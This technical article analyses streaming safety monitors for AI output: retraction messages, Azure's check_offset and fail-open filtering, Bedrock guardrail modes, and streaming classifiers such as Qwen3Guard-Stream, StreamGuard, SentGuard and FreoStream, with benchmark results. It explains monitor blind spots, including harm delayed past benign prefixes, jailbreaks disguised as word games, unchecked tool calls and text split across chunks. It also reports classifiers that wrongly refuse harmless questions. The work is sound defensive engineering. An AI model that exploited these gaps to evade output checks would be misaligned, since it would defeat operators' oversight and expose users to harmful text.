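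The incident record is the monitor's version of Flink's side output. It goes to the operator's staff, who can delete stored copies, warn the user or correct the detector that made the mistake. The monitor doesn't send a retraction at 12:15 because consumers may already have deleted the information needed to apply it, or treated the paragraph as final and taken steps they can't reverse. Silently dropping the reviewer's verdict, as Flink does with late records by default, would be much worse than dropping a late record from a sales total, because the verdict might be the only evidence that someone received dangerous text.

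Ten minutes is too short for some reviews. OpenAI's human reviewers for Trusted Contact aim to finish within an hour, so many of their reversals could come after a ten-minute deadline. Storage is rarely a reason to keep the period short. At 50 tokens a second, an agent writes 30,000 tokens in 10 minutes, or about 120 kilobytes at four characters per token. Ten thousand agents would need 1.2 gigabytes for the text, or 7.2 gigabytes if the period were an hour. A longer period mostly burdens consumers, which must be able to undo whatever they have built on the output until it is final. A program that acts only on final output would have to wait the full hour.

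A longer period also doesn't make up for unreliable first verdicts. Akidau and colleagues describe a team at Google that published quick but unreliable results and computed the correct ones every night. Customers stopped trusting the quick results, so the team rebuilt the system to make them reliable. If a monitor often retracts text it has cleared, its consumers will probably learn to ignore the "cleared" state too.

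### What a retraction message must carry

A consumer may receive output from many agents and may have stored, copied or summarized it by the time a retraction arrives. The message needs five pieces of information for the consumer to apply it correctly:

- **Stream.** An identifier for the response or agent session. Character 401 exists in thousands of responses.
- **Range.** The part of the output that no longer stands, such as characters 401 to 600. These positions should always refer to the original output, so that a replacement of a different length doesn't shift the positions of everything after it.
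- **Reason.** The rule the text broke and the detector or reviewer who found the problem. If the text contains someone's home address, the consumer may have to delete it from backups and logs too, while for a rude remark it may be enough to hide the text.
- **Version.** A number that increases with each correction to the same range. The original text is version 1.
- **Replacement.** The new text, or an explicit statement that there is none. Without this, a consumer can't tell whether to close the gap or wait for a corrected passage.

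The message for the 12:04 reversal might contain the response number (8812), the character range (401 to 600), the reason (a reviewer found a leaked home address), the version number (2), and the replacement text (the same paragraph without the address).

A full retraction in Flink repeats the row it withdraws. A safety monitor's retraction should not repeat the text it withdraws, because if that text is a home address or weapon instructions, repeating it would spread it further. The message can instead identify the text by its position, much as a deletion in an upsert stream can contain only a key. The consumer then has to keep a record of which text came from which positions.

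The replacement should be in the same message as the withdrawal. Flink sends them separately because they may have to go to different workers, but a monitor can usually send all corrections for a given response along the same path. With a single message, a reader never sees both versions at once, and reordering can't separate the withdrawal from the replacement.

### Duplicate and reordered retractions

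Duplicates are normal in systems that must not lose messages. If the connection breaks after the monitor sends a retraction but before the consumer confirms it, the message may not have arrived, so the monitor has to send it again. Applying a retraction twice is harmless if it only hides a paragraph, but it makes a running total wrong. In the Dataflow example, a consumer that applied the retraction of the 5 twice would end up with 46 instead of 51. To prevent this, the consumer records the highest version number it has applied to each range and ignores any message with the same or a lower number.

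The same rule handles corrections that arrive out of order. Suppose the reviewer retracts the paragraph at 12:04 as version 2, and at 12:06 a colleague finds that the address was a public office and restores the text as version 3. If version 3 arrives first, a consumer that applies corrections in order of arrival would restore the paragraph and then remove it permanently. A consumer that checks version numbers would ignore version 2. If version 2 had restored the text and version 3 had removed it, following the order of arrival would be a more serious mistake, because dangerous text would reappear. The rule works best if every correction covers whole chunks, so that two corrections never partly overlap.

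Flink's method of waiting for the watermark before applying changes would also put them in order, but dangerous text would stay visible during the wait. With version numbers, the consumer can apply each retraction as soon as it arrives.

A retraction can arrive before the text it withdraws. Ververica notes that in Flink, a row's insertion and withdrawal take the same path, so the insertion always comes first. A monitor that sends text through one service and retractions through another can't guarantee that order. The consumer should keep a retraction for text it hasn't received and apply it when the text arrives. Developers can easily overlook this case. Until version 2.3, when a batch held only retractions for a key with no stored data, one of Flink's functions could skip all the remaining keys in the batch and silently lose their records.

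Consumers must also keep their records long enough. *Delete message incorrectly ignored in SinkUpsertMaterializer*, an Apache Flink bug report about versions 1.14 and 1.15, describes a case in which Flink keeps a row's history for 10 hours. A deletion arrives 10 hours and 1 second after the row. Because the history is gone, Flink ignores the deletion and the row stays in the table forever. A consumer of monitored output could fail in the same way if it deleted its records at 12:10:02. If the monitor sent a retraction at 12:10:01 and it took 3 seconds to arrive, the consumer would no longer have the records needed to identify what to withdraw. The monitor should send a message when text becomes final, using the same ordered channel as the retractions, and consumers should keep their records until that message arrives.

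## Azure and Bedrock filters that check text after sending it

Microsoft and Amazon sell access to language models through their cloud services, and both offer safety filters that can check a response before or after it is sent to the customer's program. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, also reports a number, check_offset, that shows how much of the text it has checked. This number works much like a verdict watermark.

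### Azure's two streaming modes

Azure runs each response through several classifiers. The main ones rate it for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each on a four-step scale from safe to high. Optional detectors look for other problems, such as known song lyrics or articles, which Microsoft calls protected material.

Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes two ways to stream a response. In the default mode, Azure holds the text in a buffer, runs the filter on it and sends it to the user in chunks. If a chunk breaks the customer's policy, Azure returns an error instead. In the asynchronous mode, Azure sends every token as soon as the model generates it and runs the filter at the same time. When the filter finds a violation, Azure sends a signal and stops the stream, but the user may already have read the harmful part.

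Microsoft guarantees that Azure's filter signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the violating text. That is roughly 250 tokens, or 190 words, which an agent writing 50 tokens a second produces in 5 seconds. A short set of dangerous instructions could fit in that. A response shorter than 1,000 characters can reach the user in full before any signal arrives.

Computing time probably accounts for little of this allowance. Microsoft estimates that its guardrails add 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run, and an agent writing 50 tokens a second produces at most 20 characters in that time. Microsoft also says the asynchronous signal arrives in increments of up to about 1,000 characters, so most of the lag seems to come from waiting for enough text to judge, as in the earlier timeline.

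The asynchronous mode began as a preview for approved customers. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, it is now available to everyone. Microsoft suggests it for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, and recommends the default mode for chatbots in regulated industries and for any application that can't remove text it has already displayed.

Some developers choose the asynchronous mode only to make text stream more smoothly. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a widely used programming toolkit, says some users fixed slow responses that arrived in big chunks by switching to the asynchronous filter. After the switch, however, users receive text before the filter has checked it. The switch can also weaken the customer's legal protection. Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over model output, but that promise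 may not cover text that the filter flags as protected material after it has been sent.

### How check_offset works

In asynchronous mode, text and verdicts arrive in separate messages. A text message contains the next token and no verdict. An annotation message contains verdicts and no text, along with three positions in the stream:

- start_offset and end_offset mark the range of text that the verdicts apply to.
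- check_offset is the position up to which Azure has fully moderated the text.

Annotations apply only to text that Azure has already sent, and several can cover the same text.

Microsoft defines check_offset as a value that never decreases and is always less than the end_offset of any future annotation. These two properties match the conditions that make a stream processor's watermark complete, with end_offset in place of event time. If check_offset is 506, no annotation for characters 300 to 500 can still arrive, because any new annotation must end after 506. The program has therefore received every verdict on any range that ends by 506.

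The definition allows a later annotation to start before character 506 and end after it. A detector might judge characters 450 to 700 together and find a violation, even though check_offset had already passed some of that text. Text before check_offset has therefore been cleared, but a later annotation could still flag it. Microsoft also doesn't guarantee that check_offset will ever reach the end of the response, so check_offset doesn't meet the third condition for a watermark, liveness.

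All three positions count from the start of the prompt, which makes it harder to find the matching text in the response. In one of Microsoft's samples, the user's message is "What is color?", which has 14 characters, and the first range starts at 44. In the other, the message has 35 characters, counting two backslashes in the request, and the first range starts at 65. Both ranges start 30 characters past the length of the message. Microsoft doesn't explain the extra characters, which may come from formatting that the service adds around the message. A program that subtracted only the message's length would remove the wrong text. A program could instead treat the first start_offset as the position of the response's first character, which fits both samples, but Microsoft doesn't document this rule.

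One optional detector checks whether the documents the user supplied support a response. It reports positions from a different starting point, the beginning of the response. Microsoft counts these positions in Unicode code points, so an emoji usually counts as one character, while a JavaScript program would normally count it as two. Developers who use both kinds of position have to convert them separately.

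### A clean response

Microsoft's first sample stream is a reply to "What is color?" that passes every check. Microsoft leaves out some messages, but the order is clear:

| Message | check_offset | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on the prompt, all safe | – | – |
| Text, beginning "Color is a" | – | – |
| Annotation, safe in all four categories | 44 | 44–198 |
| More messages, not shown | – | – |
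| "stop", meaning that the model has finished | – | – |
| Annotation, safe in all four categories | 506 | 44–571 |
| [DONE], which closes the stream | – | – |

The first annotation marks 154 characters as safe, but check_offset is still at 44, the start of the reply, so further checks on that text must still have been possible. Either another detector had not finished, or the same detectors were going to check the passage again together with the text that followed. The last annotation also starts at 44, which fits the second explanation.

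A program that stops reading at "stop", when the model has finished writing, would miss the last annotation, which covers the whole range from 44 to 571. Here that annotation reports no violation, but it could have, and the program would have kept the text on the screen and saved it as clean. Another program might store the reason for ending from whichever message came last. Because the last annotation leaves that field empty, this program would overwrite "stop" and could treat the response as unfinished.

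The bug report *Nullpointer when using Azure Open AI and streaming* (berjanjonker, 2025) describes a crash in Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications in Java. The model answered "How are you?" normally, and then the framework failed on a message with no text. berjanjonker traced the crash to the asynchronous filter, which had sent its verdict after the reply ended. The developers merged a fix less than three weeks after the report.

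OpenAI's Python library had a similar problem. JensMadsen (2024), in *Typing*, reported that the library's type definitions require every message to have a field called delta, which holds new text, but that Azure omits it from annotation messages. In March 2025, another user wrote that the mismatch caused errors and made the library unusable with the asynchronous filter. A developer can prevent these errors by skipping every message without text, but this would also discard the filter's verdicts.

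### What the end of the stream leaves unclear

The clean sample ends with check_offset at 506, although its last annotation covers text up to 571. The final 65 characters are in a range marked safe, but Azure never reports them as fully moderated. The check_offset value may run a step behind, with no further message to update it, or a detector may never have finished checking those characters. Microsoft doesn't specify which.

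Under the definition of a verdict watermark, those characters are still unjudged. A program that waited for check_offset to reach 571 would never clear them. It could instead treat [DONE] as proof that every detector had finished, which may be true but is undocumented. A final watermark like Flink's would remove the ambiguity, but Azure's [DONE] contains neither a final check_offset nor the length of the response. If the last few words matter, as they might in medical advice, the developer could check them separately or use the default mode.

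Microsoft's samples also don't show what happens when the filter finds a violation after "stop". Azure would presumably send a second message with content_filter, its label for blocked text, as the reason for ending, and a program should let that override the earlier "stop". If the connection breaks before [DONE], the program should treat all text after the last check_offset as unjudged, because the missing messages might have included a violation.

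The streaming guide describes no way to send a correction once the stream has closed. A Microsoft employee or a slower system that later found a problem with the text would need another way to notify the consumer. The allowed verdict lateness therefore ends when the stream closes, even for text the filter cleared just before then.

### A blocked response

In the second sample, the user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude". Azure sends the lyrics token by token, followed by two annotations for the same range:

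| Message | check_offset | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation, safe for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence | 65 | 65–1056 |
| Annotation, protected text detected, stream ends with content_filter | 65 | 65–1056 |
| [DONE] | – | – |

After the first annotation, a program would have four safe verdicts on 991 characters. If it ignored check_offset, it might save the lyrics as checked text or pass them to another model. The next message blocks the same 991 characters for a reason that the first four categories don't cover. Relying on check_offset would have prevented the mistake, because the offset was still at 65 and no part of the lyrics had been cleared.

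This supports reading check_offset as the lowest position reached by any of several detectors. Results for four categories already covered the whole range, but check_offset did not move while the check for protected material was pending. But this is only one short sample, and Microsoft doesn't state how it computes the number. No message in the clean sample mentions protected material. That detector may have been switched off, or it may send a result only when it finds something, so a program can't tell from a missing result whether a particular check took place.

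Annotations apply only to text already sent, so at least 991 characters of lyrics in the sample had left the service before the block. Microsoft's promise allows about 1,000 characters.

After the block, check_offset is still 65, whereas a verdict watermark would move past the lyrics once every detector had judged them. The difference does no harm here because the stream is over, but it means a program must act on the violation as soon as it arrives, without waiting for check_offset to pass the text.

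The violation message gives the range and reason that a retraction needs, but no version number or replacement text. The text messages include a response ID, but the violation message's ID field is empty, so a program can match it to a response only by the connection it arrived on. A program that puts messages from many responses into one queue has to add the ID itself. Any program that receives the flagged text also has to remove it from the screen and from anywhere it was stored, because Azure only stops sending more. Microsoft strongly recommends that developers read the annotations and redact text where necessary. It calls the positions low-granularity, so removing the whole range may also remove some harmless text.

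Flagged text doesn't always stop the stream. If a customer sets an optional detector to annotate only, a flagged passage comes back as detected but not filtered, and the model keeps writing. A customer can also allow text rated low for violence and block only medium and high. A program that checks only for content_filter would miss both cases.

Both samples date from 2023 and use GPT-3.5 Turbo, so details such as the 30 extra characters may have changed. As of June 2026, Microsoft's reference for the Responses API, a newer way to call OpenAI's models, still lists the offsets as a required part of each filter result.

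### When text goes unfiltered

Azure's filter fails open, so if it is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* still stated this as of April 2026. Microsoft doesn't give the time limit.

The rule weakens the default mode's main guarantee. Microsoft describes text in that mode as fully vetted before the user receives it, but a response that completes without the filter hasn't been fully vetted. An outage or overload could also affect many customers' responses at once, because the filter is more likely to be slow when requests are queuing.

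A program can detect the failure only by looking for an error object with the code content_filter_error and the message "The contents are not filtered". The request still returns status 200, the usual code for success, and the model's text looks normal, so a program that checks only the status code and the reason the text ended would accept the response. Microsoft advises developers to check for this error as well.

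The field that holds the error was named content_filter_result in Microsoft's November 2025 documentation and is named content_filter_results on the 2026 page. A program that looked only for the old name would miss the error and proceed as if the filter had run. The error's code is text in Microsoft's example but a whole number in its reference for the Responses API. It is therefore safest to check for an error under either name, regardless of its code.

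Microsoft's only example is a response that arrives all at once, so it doesn't show where the error would appear in a stream or what would happen to check_offset. If check_offset moved past unfiltered text, the effect would be the same as dropping a stuck detector from the verdict watermark. If it didn't move, the only sign of the error would be that the stream ended without check_offset advancing. Missing verdicts can have other causes. For empty filter results, Microsoft advises checking whether annotations are turned on and whether the program uses a recent enough version of the interface. In each case, the program should treat the text as unjudged.

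A developer can make the application fail closed by withholding any response that comes with an error or without verdicts. This works if the application has received the whole response and hasn't shown it to anyone. In asynchronous mode, the user may have read everything before the application detects that the filter failed.

The streaming modes also cover only text, while agents can do harm through tool calls. As of June 2026, Microsoft offers separate checks on tool calls and on the results that tools return, but both are previews and work only for agents built in its own Agent Service. A guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on its model. In Microsoft's example, the model has a violence check on its input and output, and the agent has its own version of that check but none for tools, so nothing scans the agent's tool calls for violence. Even if a check_offset covers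 all of an agent's text, it doesn't show whether the emails or commands the agent has sent were checked.

### Amazon Bedrock's modes

Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several companies through Amazon's cloud service AWS, gives developers a similar choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In synchronous mode, the default, Bedrock holds one or more chunks of the response and applies the customer's policies before sending them. In asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk immediately and scans it in the background. If the scan finds inappropriate content, Bedrock blocks later chunks.

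AWS says the synchronous mode is more accurate because the guardrail scans every chunk before the user receives it. Scanning first reduces users' exposure to harmful text, but it is no reason to expect fewer wrong verdicts.

A consumer gets less information from Bedrock's asynchronous mode, as AWS documents it, than from Azure's:

| | Azure asynchronous | Bedrock asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| After a violation | Signals it and stops the stream | Blocks later chunks |
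| Limit on how late the block can come | About 1,000 characters | None given |
| Progress marker | check_offset | None described |
| Position of the flagged text | start_offset and end_offset | None described |
| Text already sent | Developer must remove it | No procedure described |

Without a progress marker, a program can't tell which text the guardrail has passed and which it hasn't reached. If no block has come after 2,000 characters, the guardrail may have passed all of them, or it may be 500 characters behind. The program therefore can't treat any of the text as cleared while the stream is running. The guide also doesn't specify whether the scan has finished when the stream ends.

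For agents, AWS lets developers set how many characters are generated between guardrail checks. A larger interval produces larger chunks and fewer checks. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters and a minimum of 1. In its example, an interval of 3 splits "Hello, I am an Agent" into six pieces, while an interval of 20 or more leaves it whole.

At 50 tokens a second, an agent fills a 50-character chunk in a quarter of a second, so the wait is barely noticeable. However, a 1,000-token response, or about 4,000 characters, would need 80 checks. With 500-character chunks, it would need only eight, but each chunk would take 2.5 seconds to fill. Small chunks also give the detector less text to analyze. In AWS's first example, the word "Agent" is split between two chunks, and a phone number could be split the same way. AWS doesn't specify whether the guardrail reads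 earlier chunks along with the new one. If it doesn't, it could miss the split number. Some classifiers reduce this problem by waiting for the end of a sentence.

Bedrock's asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information. Masking replaces sensitive text, such as a phone number, with a placeholder and leaves the rest of the response intact. In synchronous mode, Bedrock can do this while it holds the chunk. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock has already sent the number by the time the guardrail detects it, and AWS doesn't describe any way to replace it afterwards.

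A team that relies on masking could lose it by changing this setting to make responses faster. AWS warns about this but doesn't explain whether the guardrail would then block text with personal data or let it through. The team should test which happens, using invented personal details, before making the change.

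## Classifiers that judge unfinished responses

A filter that checks text while the model is still writing, as Bedrock's does every 50 characters by default, has to judge a response before it is complete. An early verdict reduces exposure, but the detector has less text to base it on. Four recent detectors take different approaches to this problem:

- Qwen3Guard-Stream labels every token as safe, controversial or unsafe. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, present it together with Qwen3Guard-Gen, a version that reads complete responses.
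- StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues published in April 2026, gives each token a score that forecasts whether the rest of the response will be harmful.
- SentGuard, which Yu and colleagues published in June 2026, checks each sentence while the model writes the next one, and releases only sentences that pass.
- FreoStream, by Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, begins with token labels. When it flags a token, a second model predicts how the response will continue and reasons about whether it is harmful.

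### Why a prefix can mislead

The first nine words of "She shot the bride and groom outside the church, then spent a week editing the photos" seem to describe a murder, and only the ending shows that she is a photographer. A detector that gives its verdict at "church" raises a false alarm. Wang and colleagues give a more realistic case, in which a detector blocks a response at the word "overdose" even though the response is about preventing overdoses.

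A prefix, the part of a response written so far, can also look safer than the complete text. Many harmful answers begin with a harmless introduction. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, can hide the harm for longer, for instance by disguising the request as a word game. If two responses have the same opening and only one becomes harmful, a detector that sees only the opening cannot classify both correctly.

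Detectors built for complete responses handle unfinished ones badly. Qwen3Guard-Gen was among the most accurate detectors in Yu and colleagues' comparison when it read whole responses. When it read sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe responses in their StreamSafe test set at some point. Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%, and Qwen3Guard-Stream, whose training included unfinished responses, flagged 13%.

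### Where the training labels come from

To learn to judge prefixes, a detector needs labeled prefixes, but most safety datasets label only complete responses. If an unsafe response starts with "The", copying its label to every prefix would teach the detector that "The" alone is unsafe. The four teams solved this problem in different ways.

Zhao and colleagues search each unsafe response for the token where it becomes unsafe. They cut the response after each token and have several language models continue the resulting prefix. Qwen3Guard-Gen, which was trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, then judges the results. If it finds at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, the prefix fails the first test. Language models can turn a harmless opening into harmful text, so a second model judges only the prefix, without guessing what comes next. The first token at which the prefix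 fails both tests is the boundary. Earlier tokens are labelled safe, and the boundary token and all later ones get the response's original label.

StreamGuard's training also uses sampled continuations, but it needs no boundary. For each prefix, four language models write four continuations each, and Qwen3Guard-Gen scores every completed response from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The average is the prefix's target:

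v = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₆) / 16

If 12 of the 16 continuations score 1 and the others score 0, the target is 0.75. StreamGuard learns to predict this number and classifies a prefix as unsafe when its prediction exceeds 0.5. It can therefore flag a prefix that is still harmless but usually leads to harmful content. The prompts and responses come from four public datasets.

SentGuard was trained on StreamSafe, a set of about 62,000 examples made from 8,900 complete conversations. Some of the conversations were already public, and the rest are safe and unsafe answers that language models gave to simulated harmful requests. Annotations mark the first sentence with evidence of harm. Yu and colleagues take up to two safe prefixes that end before that sentence and up to three unsafe ones that end just after the harm begins, so the training concentrates on the point where the correct verdict changes.

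Wang and colleagues trained the second model in FreoStream on 6,240 responses, including answers to jailbreaks and harmless answers on sensitive subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4o read the start of each response, predicted the rest, and then wrote the reasoning for the verdict. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the predictions with what followed, and Wang and colleagues removed the poor predictions. Qwen3Guard-Stream supplied the token labels for the first stage.

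Three of the four detectors therefore learned from the judgments of Qwen3Guard models. They may share some mistakes, so if a monitor requires verdicts from two of them, the second verdict is probably less independent than it seems.

### What an F1 score measures

Papers on safety detectors usually report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision (P) is the share of flagged responses that really are unsafe. Recall (R) is the share of unsafe responses that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

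F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a test contains 100 unsafe responses and a detector flags 90 responses, 80 of them unsafe. Precision is 80/90, or 89%, and recall is 80%. F1 is 0.842, which the papers would write as 84.2. A detector can't get a high F1 by flagging everything, which lowers precision, or by flagging only the most obvious cases, which lowers recall.

Kavumba and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter versions of StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream, counting Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe:

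| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | StreamGuard |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on users' prompts | 86.7 | 88.2 |
| F1 on streamed responses | 80.4 | 81.9 |
| Warning by the end of the marked sentence | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Later warning | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| No warning | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| False alarms on harmless text that resembles unsafe text | 4.6% | 4.5% |

StreamGuard gains 1.5 points on both average F1 scores, one over seven prompt datasets and the other over six response datasets. The gain on prompts can't come from better handling of partial text, because the detector reads complete prompts. On streamed responses, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream scores 81.0, higher than the larger version, so StreamGuard leads the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model by only 0.9 points. Qwen3Guard-Gen scores 83.6 when it reads the complete responses. Judging text as it arrives still loses some accuracy, and Zhao and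 colleagues likewise found a gap of about two points between their own two versions.

F1 has two limitations for monitor operators. It doesn't measure timing, since a response counts as flagged whether the warning comes at the first token or the last. It also depends on how common unsafe responses are in the test. SentGuard flags an average of 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences across five test sets, and wrongly flags 7.41% of safe ones. If 100 of a service's 100,000 responses were unsafe, those rates would give about 90 correct early warnings and 7,400 false alarms. Ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms, because many safe responses in these tests answer risky-sounding prompts, but correct warnings could still be a small minority of all warnings.

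### How early the warnings come

To measure timing, Zhao and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream's first warning fell within that sentence in nearly 86% of cases. They also tested 569 responses that included the model's written reasoning, which is longer and less orderly. Qwen3Guard-Stream caught unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of these. At 50 tokens a second, an agent writes 128 tokens in 2.6 seconds.

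The on-time figures in the table come from the same 813 responses. They provide little evidence about detecting harm that appears late, because the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the examples, as Kavumba and colleagues note. All 813 responses are also unsafe, so a detector that flagged everything immediately would always be on time.

The on-time rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate, and the two rose and fell together in Kavumba and colleagues' variants of StreamGuard. When they trained it on the worst of each prefix's 16 continuations instead of the average, on-time warnings rose from 92.6% to 95.1%, but false alarms rose from 4.5% to 6.8% and F1 on streamed responses fell to 79.0. Training on the best continuation lowered false alarms to 4.1% but also lowered on-time warnings to 82.5%.

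Yu and colleagues measured how many unsafe responses each detector flagged within two sentences, and how many safe responses it wrongly flagged at any point. These are their results on the four test sets made by other researchers:

| Test set | SentGuard: caught within two sentences | Qwen3Guard-Stream: caught within two sentences | SentGuard: false alarms | Qwen3Guard-Stream: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
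| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

SentGuard catches unsafe responses earlier than Qwen3Guard-Stream on all four test sets, with a similar rate of false alarms. Its advantage is largest on WildGuardTest, where Qwen3Guard-Stream has caught only 67% of unsafe responses even after six sentences. However, SentGuard is no more accurate on complete responses. Its average F1 of 88.7 is the highest in the comparison, but that average includes its own StreamSafe test set. Without StreamSafe, its average would be about 86.2, slightly below Qwen3Guard-Gen's 86.8.

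The harmful text may start before the first flagged token, because the detector flags a response only once it has enough evidence. A retraction should therefore cover more than the flagged token and what follows. Withdrawing the whole sentence is a reasonable minimum, and instructions that build on each other may require withdrawing the whole response.

### Waiting for a second unsafe label

A detector that labels every token has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it mislabels one safe token in 1,000, and its errors are independent. It would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of safe 1,000-token responses, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63. With the same error rate per check, a detector that made only 16 checks per response would raise a false alarm in 1.6% of them.

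Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk with a debouncing rule, under which the classifier raises a warning only when it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial. Kavumba and colleagues similarly require two consecutive unsafe predictions. In the example, the rule would cut the chance of a false alarm from 63% to about 0.1% if errors on neighbouring tokens were independent. The real benefit must be smaller, because a detector that misclassifies "She shot the bride" will probably still be wrong one token later. Neither paper reports results without the rule, so its effect is unknown.

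The rule delays a warning by one token, or 20 milliseconds at 50 tokens a second. It also never raises a warning if the last token is the first one the detector labels unsafe, because no second label follows. This could matter for a tool call whose final argument makes it dangerous. The monitor can catch this case by treating a single unsafe label as a warning when the end marker arrives.

Waiting for repeated labels would cause a longer delay in a detector that judges text sentence by sentence. SentGuard's chunks average 10 tokens, so a second unsafe verdict would take at least another 10 tokens to arrive. SentGuard acts on the first unsafe verdict, and Yu and colleagues count even its "uncertain" label as unsafe in their main tests.

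### Asking a slower model before blocking

To limit false alarms, FreoStream stops a response only if two models both judge it unsafe. A token classifier runs continuously, and an unsafe label from it starts a second model. This model writes a short prediction of the rest of the response, reasons about the partial response and the prediction together, and gives its own verdict.

Wang and colleagues also retrained the token classifier to resist jailbreaks. Training adjusts a model along a gradient, the direction that reduces its errors. They computed one gradient from the token labels, g_s, and another from the reasoning examples, g_r, and kept only the part of g_r that is parallel to g_s:

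g = g_s + λ · (g_r · g_s / |g_s|²) · g_s, with λ = 1

The result is always a multiple of g_s, so the reasoning examples change the size of each training step but not the line along which it moves. Any improvement may therefore come mainly from the additional token-labelled data. The paper does not test the effect of the reasoning examples separately from the effect of that data.

The table shows each part's effect on answers from GPT-4o, averaged over four kinds of jailbreak and four sets of sensitive but harmless questions. GPT-5 judged whether each jailbreak succeeded and whether each harmless question went unanswered.

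| | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 billion parameters | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| With retraining only | 12.0% | 28.7% |
| With the second opinion only | 17.1% | 7.1% |
| FreoStream (both) | 12.5% | 7.2% |

The second opinion removes about three quarters of the wrong refusals and lets through only slightly more jailbreaks. The improvement is smaller with answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, where the share of harmless questions refused falls from 19.4% to 9.4% and the share of jailbreaks that succeed falls from 8.6% to 6.4%.

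Two of the four jailbreak methods also appear in FreoStream's training data, which makes the test easier. The jailbreak success rate still fell for the two that don't, from 36.3% to 27.4% for WordGame, which hides requests in word puzzles, and from 4.0% to 2.3% for EquaCode, which hides them in equations and code. FreoStream also appears to help larger versions of Qwen3Guard-Stream, but the size of that gain is uncertain because the paper gives two different sets of scores for the unmodified 8-billion-parameter model.

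The agent keeps writing while the second model checks the flagged text. If the check took 2 seconds, an agent writing 50 tokens a second would add 100 tokens before FreoStream could stop it. The verdict watermark should therefore stay just before the flagged token until the second verdict arrives. Otherwise, the monitor would clear text that one of its detectors has flagged as unsafe.

*PGuard* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for models that also accept images. Its fast classifier scores every token on all traffic, and only flagged content goes to a separate reasoning model. As with OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, this makes a slow detector practical, but the slow detector can't catch anything the fast one misses.

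### Chunk size and overlapping context

Yu and colleagues argue that sentences are a better unit than single tokens, which carry too little meaning for stable verdicts. Their results fit this view but don't prove it, because SentGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream also differ in size, design and training data. Training affected how early SentGuard caught unsafe responses. When they trained it only on complete conversations but still checked every sentence, it caught 61% of WildGuardTest's unsafe responses within two sentences. Adding prefixes to the training raised this to 89%.

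SentGuard splits text at commas as well as at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, so its chunks are often shorter than a sentence. Token-level checking would still need about ten times as many verdicts.

Cutting text into small chunks does little harm if the detector can still read what came before. SentGuard receives the user's question and the whole response so far at every check, so a phone number split between two chunks is complete by the second check. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a token-level detector, instead keeps its internal results for earlier tokens and processes only the new one, so its total work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the response.

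Submitting the whole prefix again at each check takes much more computation. Zhao and colleagues simulated this with Qwen3Guard-Gen and 32-token chunks. A 1,024-token response needs 32 checks. The first processes 32 tokens, the second 64, and so on, for a total of 16,896 tokens. Doubling the length of the response would nearly quadruple the total. A server can avoid much of this computation by storing its work on the earlier text.

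Overlapping chunks are a compromise. If a detector reads each new 100 tokens together with the 50 before them, it processes about 1.5 times as many tokens as it would without overlap. Any passage of up to 50 tokens then appears whole in at least one check, which is enough for a phone number or a home address but not for instructions whose first and last steps are several paragraphs apart. None of the four papers tests one detector with several chunk sizes or overlaps, so developers have to find the right values on their own data.

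### How much delay the checks add

For a detector that runs alongside the model, the important number is its speed relative to the model's. If a check takes r milliseconds and the model writes a token every g milliseconds, Kavumba and colleagues call ρ = r/g the decision ratio. They estimate how many additional tokens reach the user while the detector is working as

max(0, ⌈ρ⌉ − 1),

where ⌈ρ⌉ is ρ rounded up to a whole number. When ρ is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token, so the estimate is zero. The largest StreamGuard takes 9.5 milliseconds per check. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model takes 99.2 milliseconds per token, so ρ is about 0.1. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes 9.8, which makes ρ 0.97 and leaves almost no margin.

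At 750 tokens a second, the speed of OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, each token takes 1.33 milliseconds and ρ would be about 7. The formula gives seven extra tokens for a single check, but a detector that checked tokens one at a time would fall further behind with each token. To keep up, it would have to process about eight tokens together, in effect checking small chunks.

SentGuard adds only 36 milliseconds at ordinary writing speeds, because its checks run while the model writes. It also saves computing by stopping unsafe responses early. On WildGuardTest, it gave its first unsafe verdict after about 5% of the response on average, which saved 451 tokens per response. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that likewise checks text before release, one token at a time. According to Wang and colleagues, FreoStream responds about as fast as Qwen3Guard-Stream alone, because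 the second model runs in parallel.

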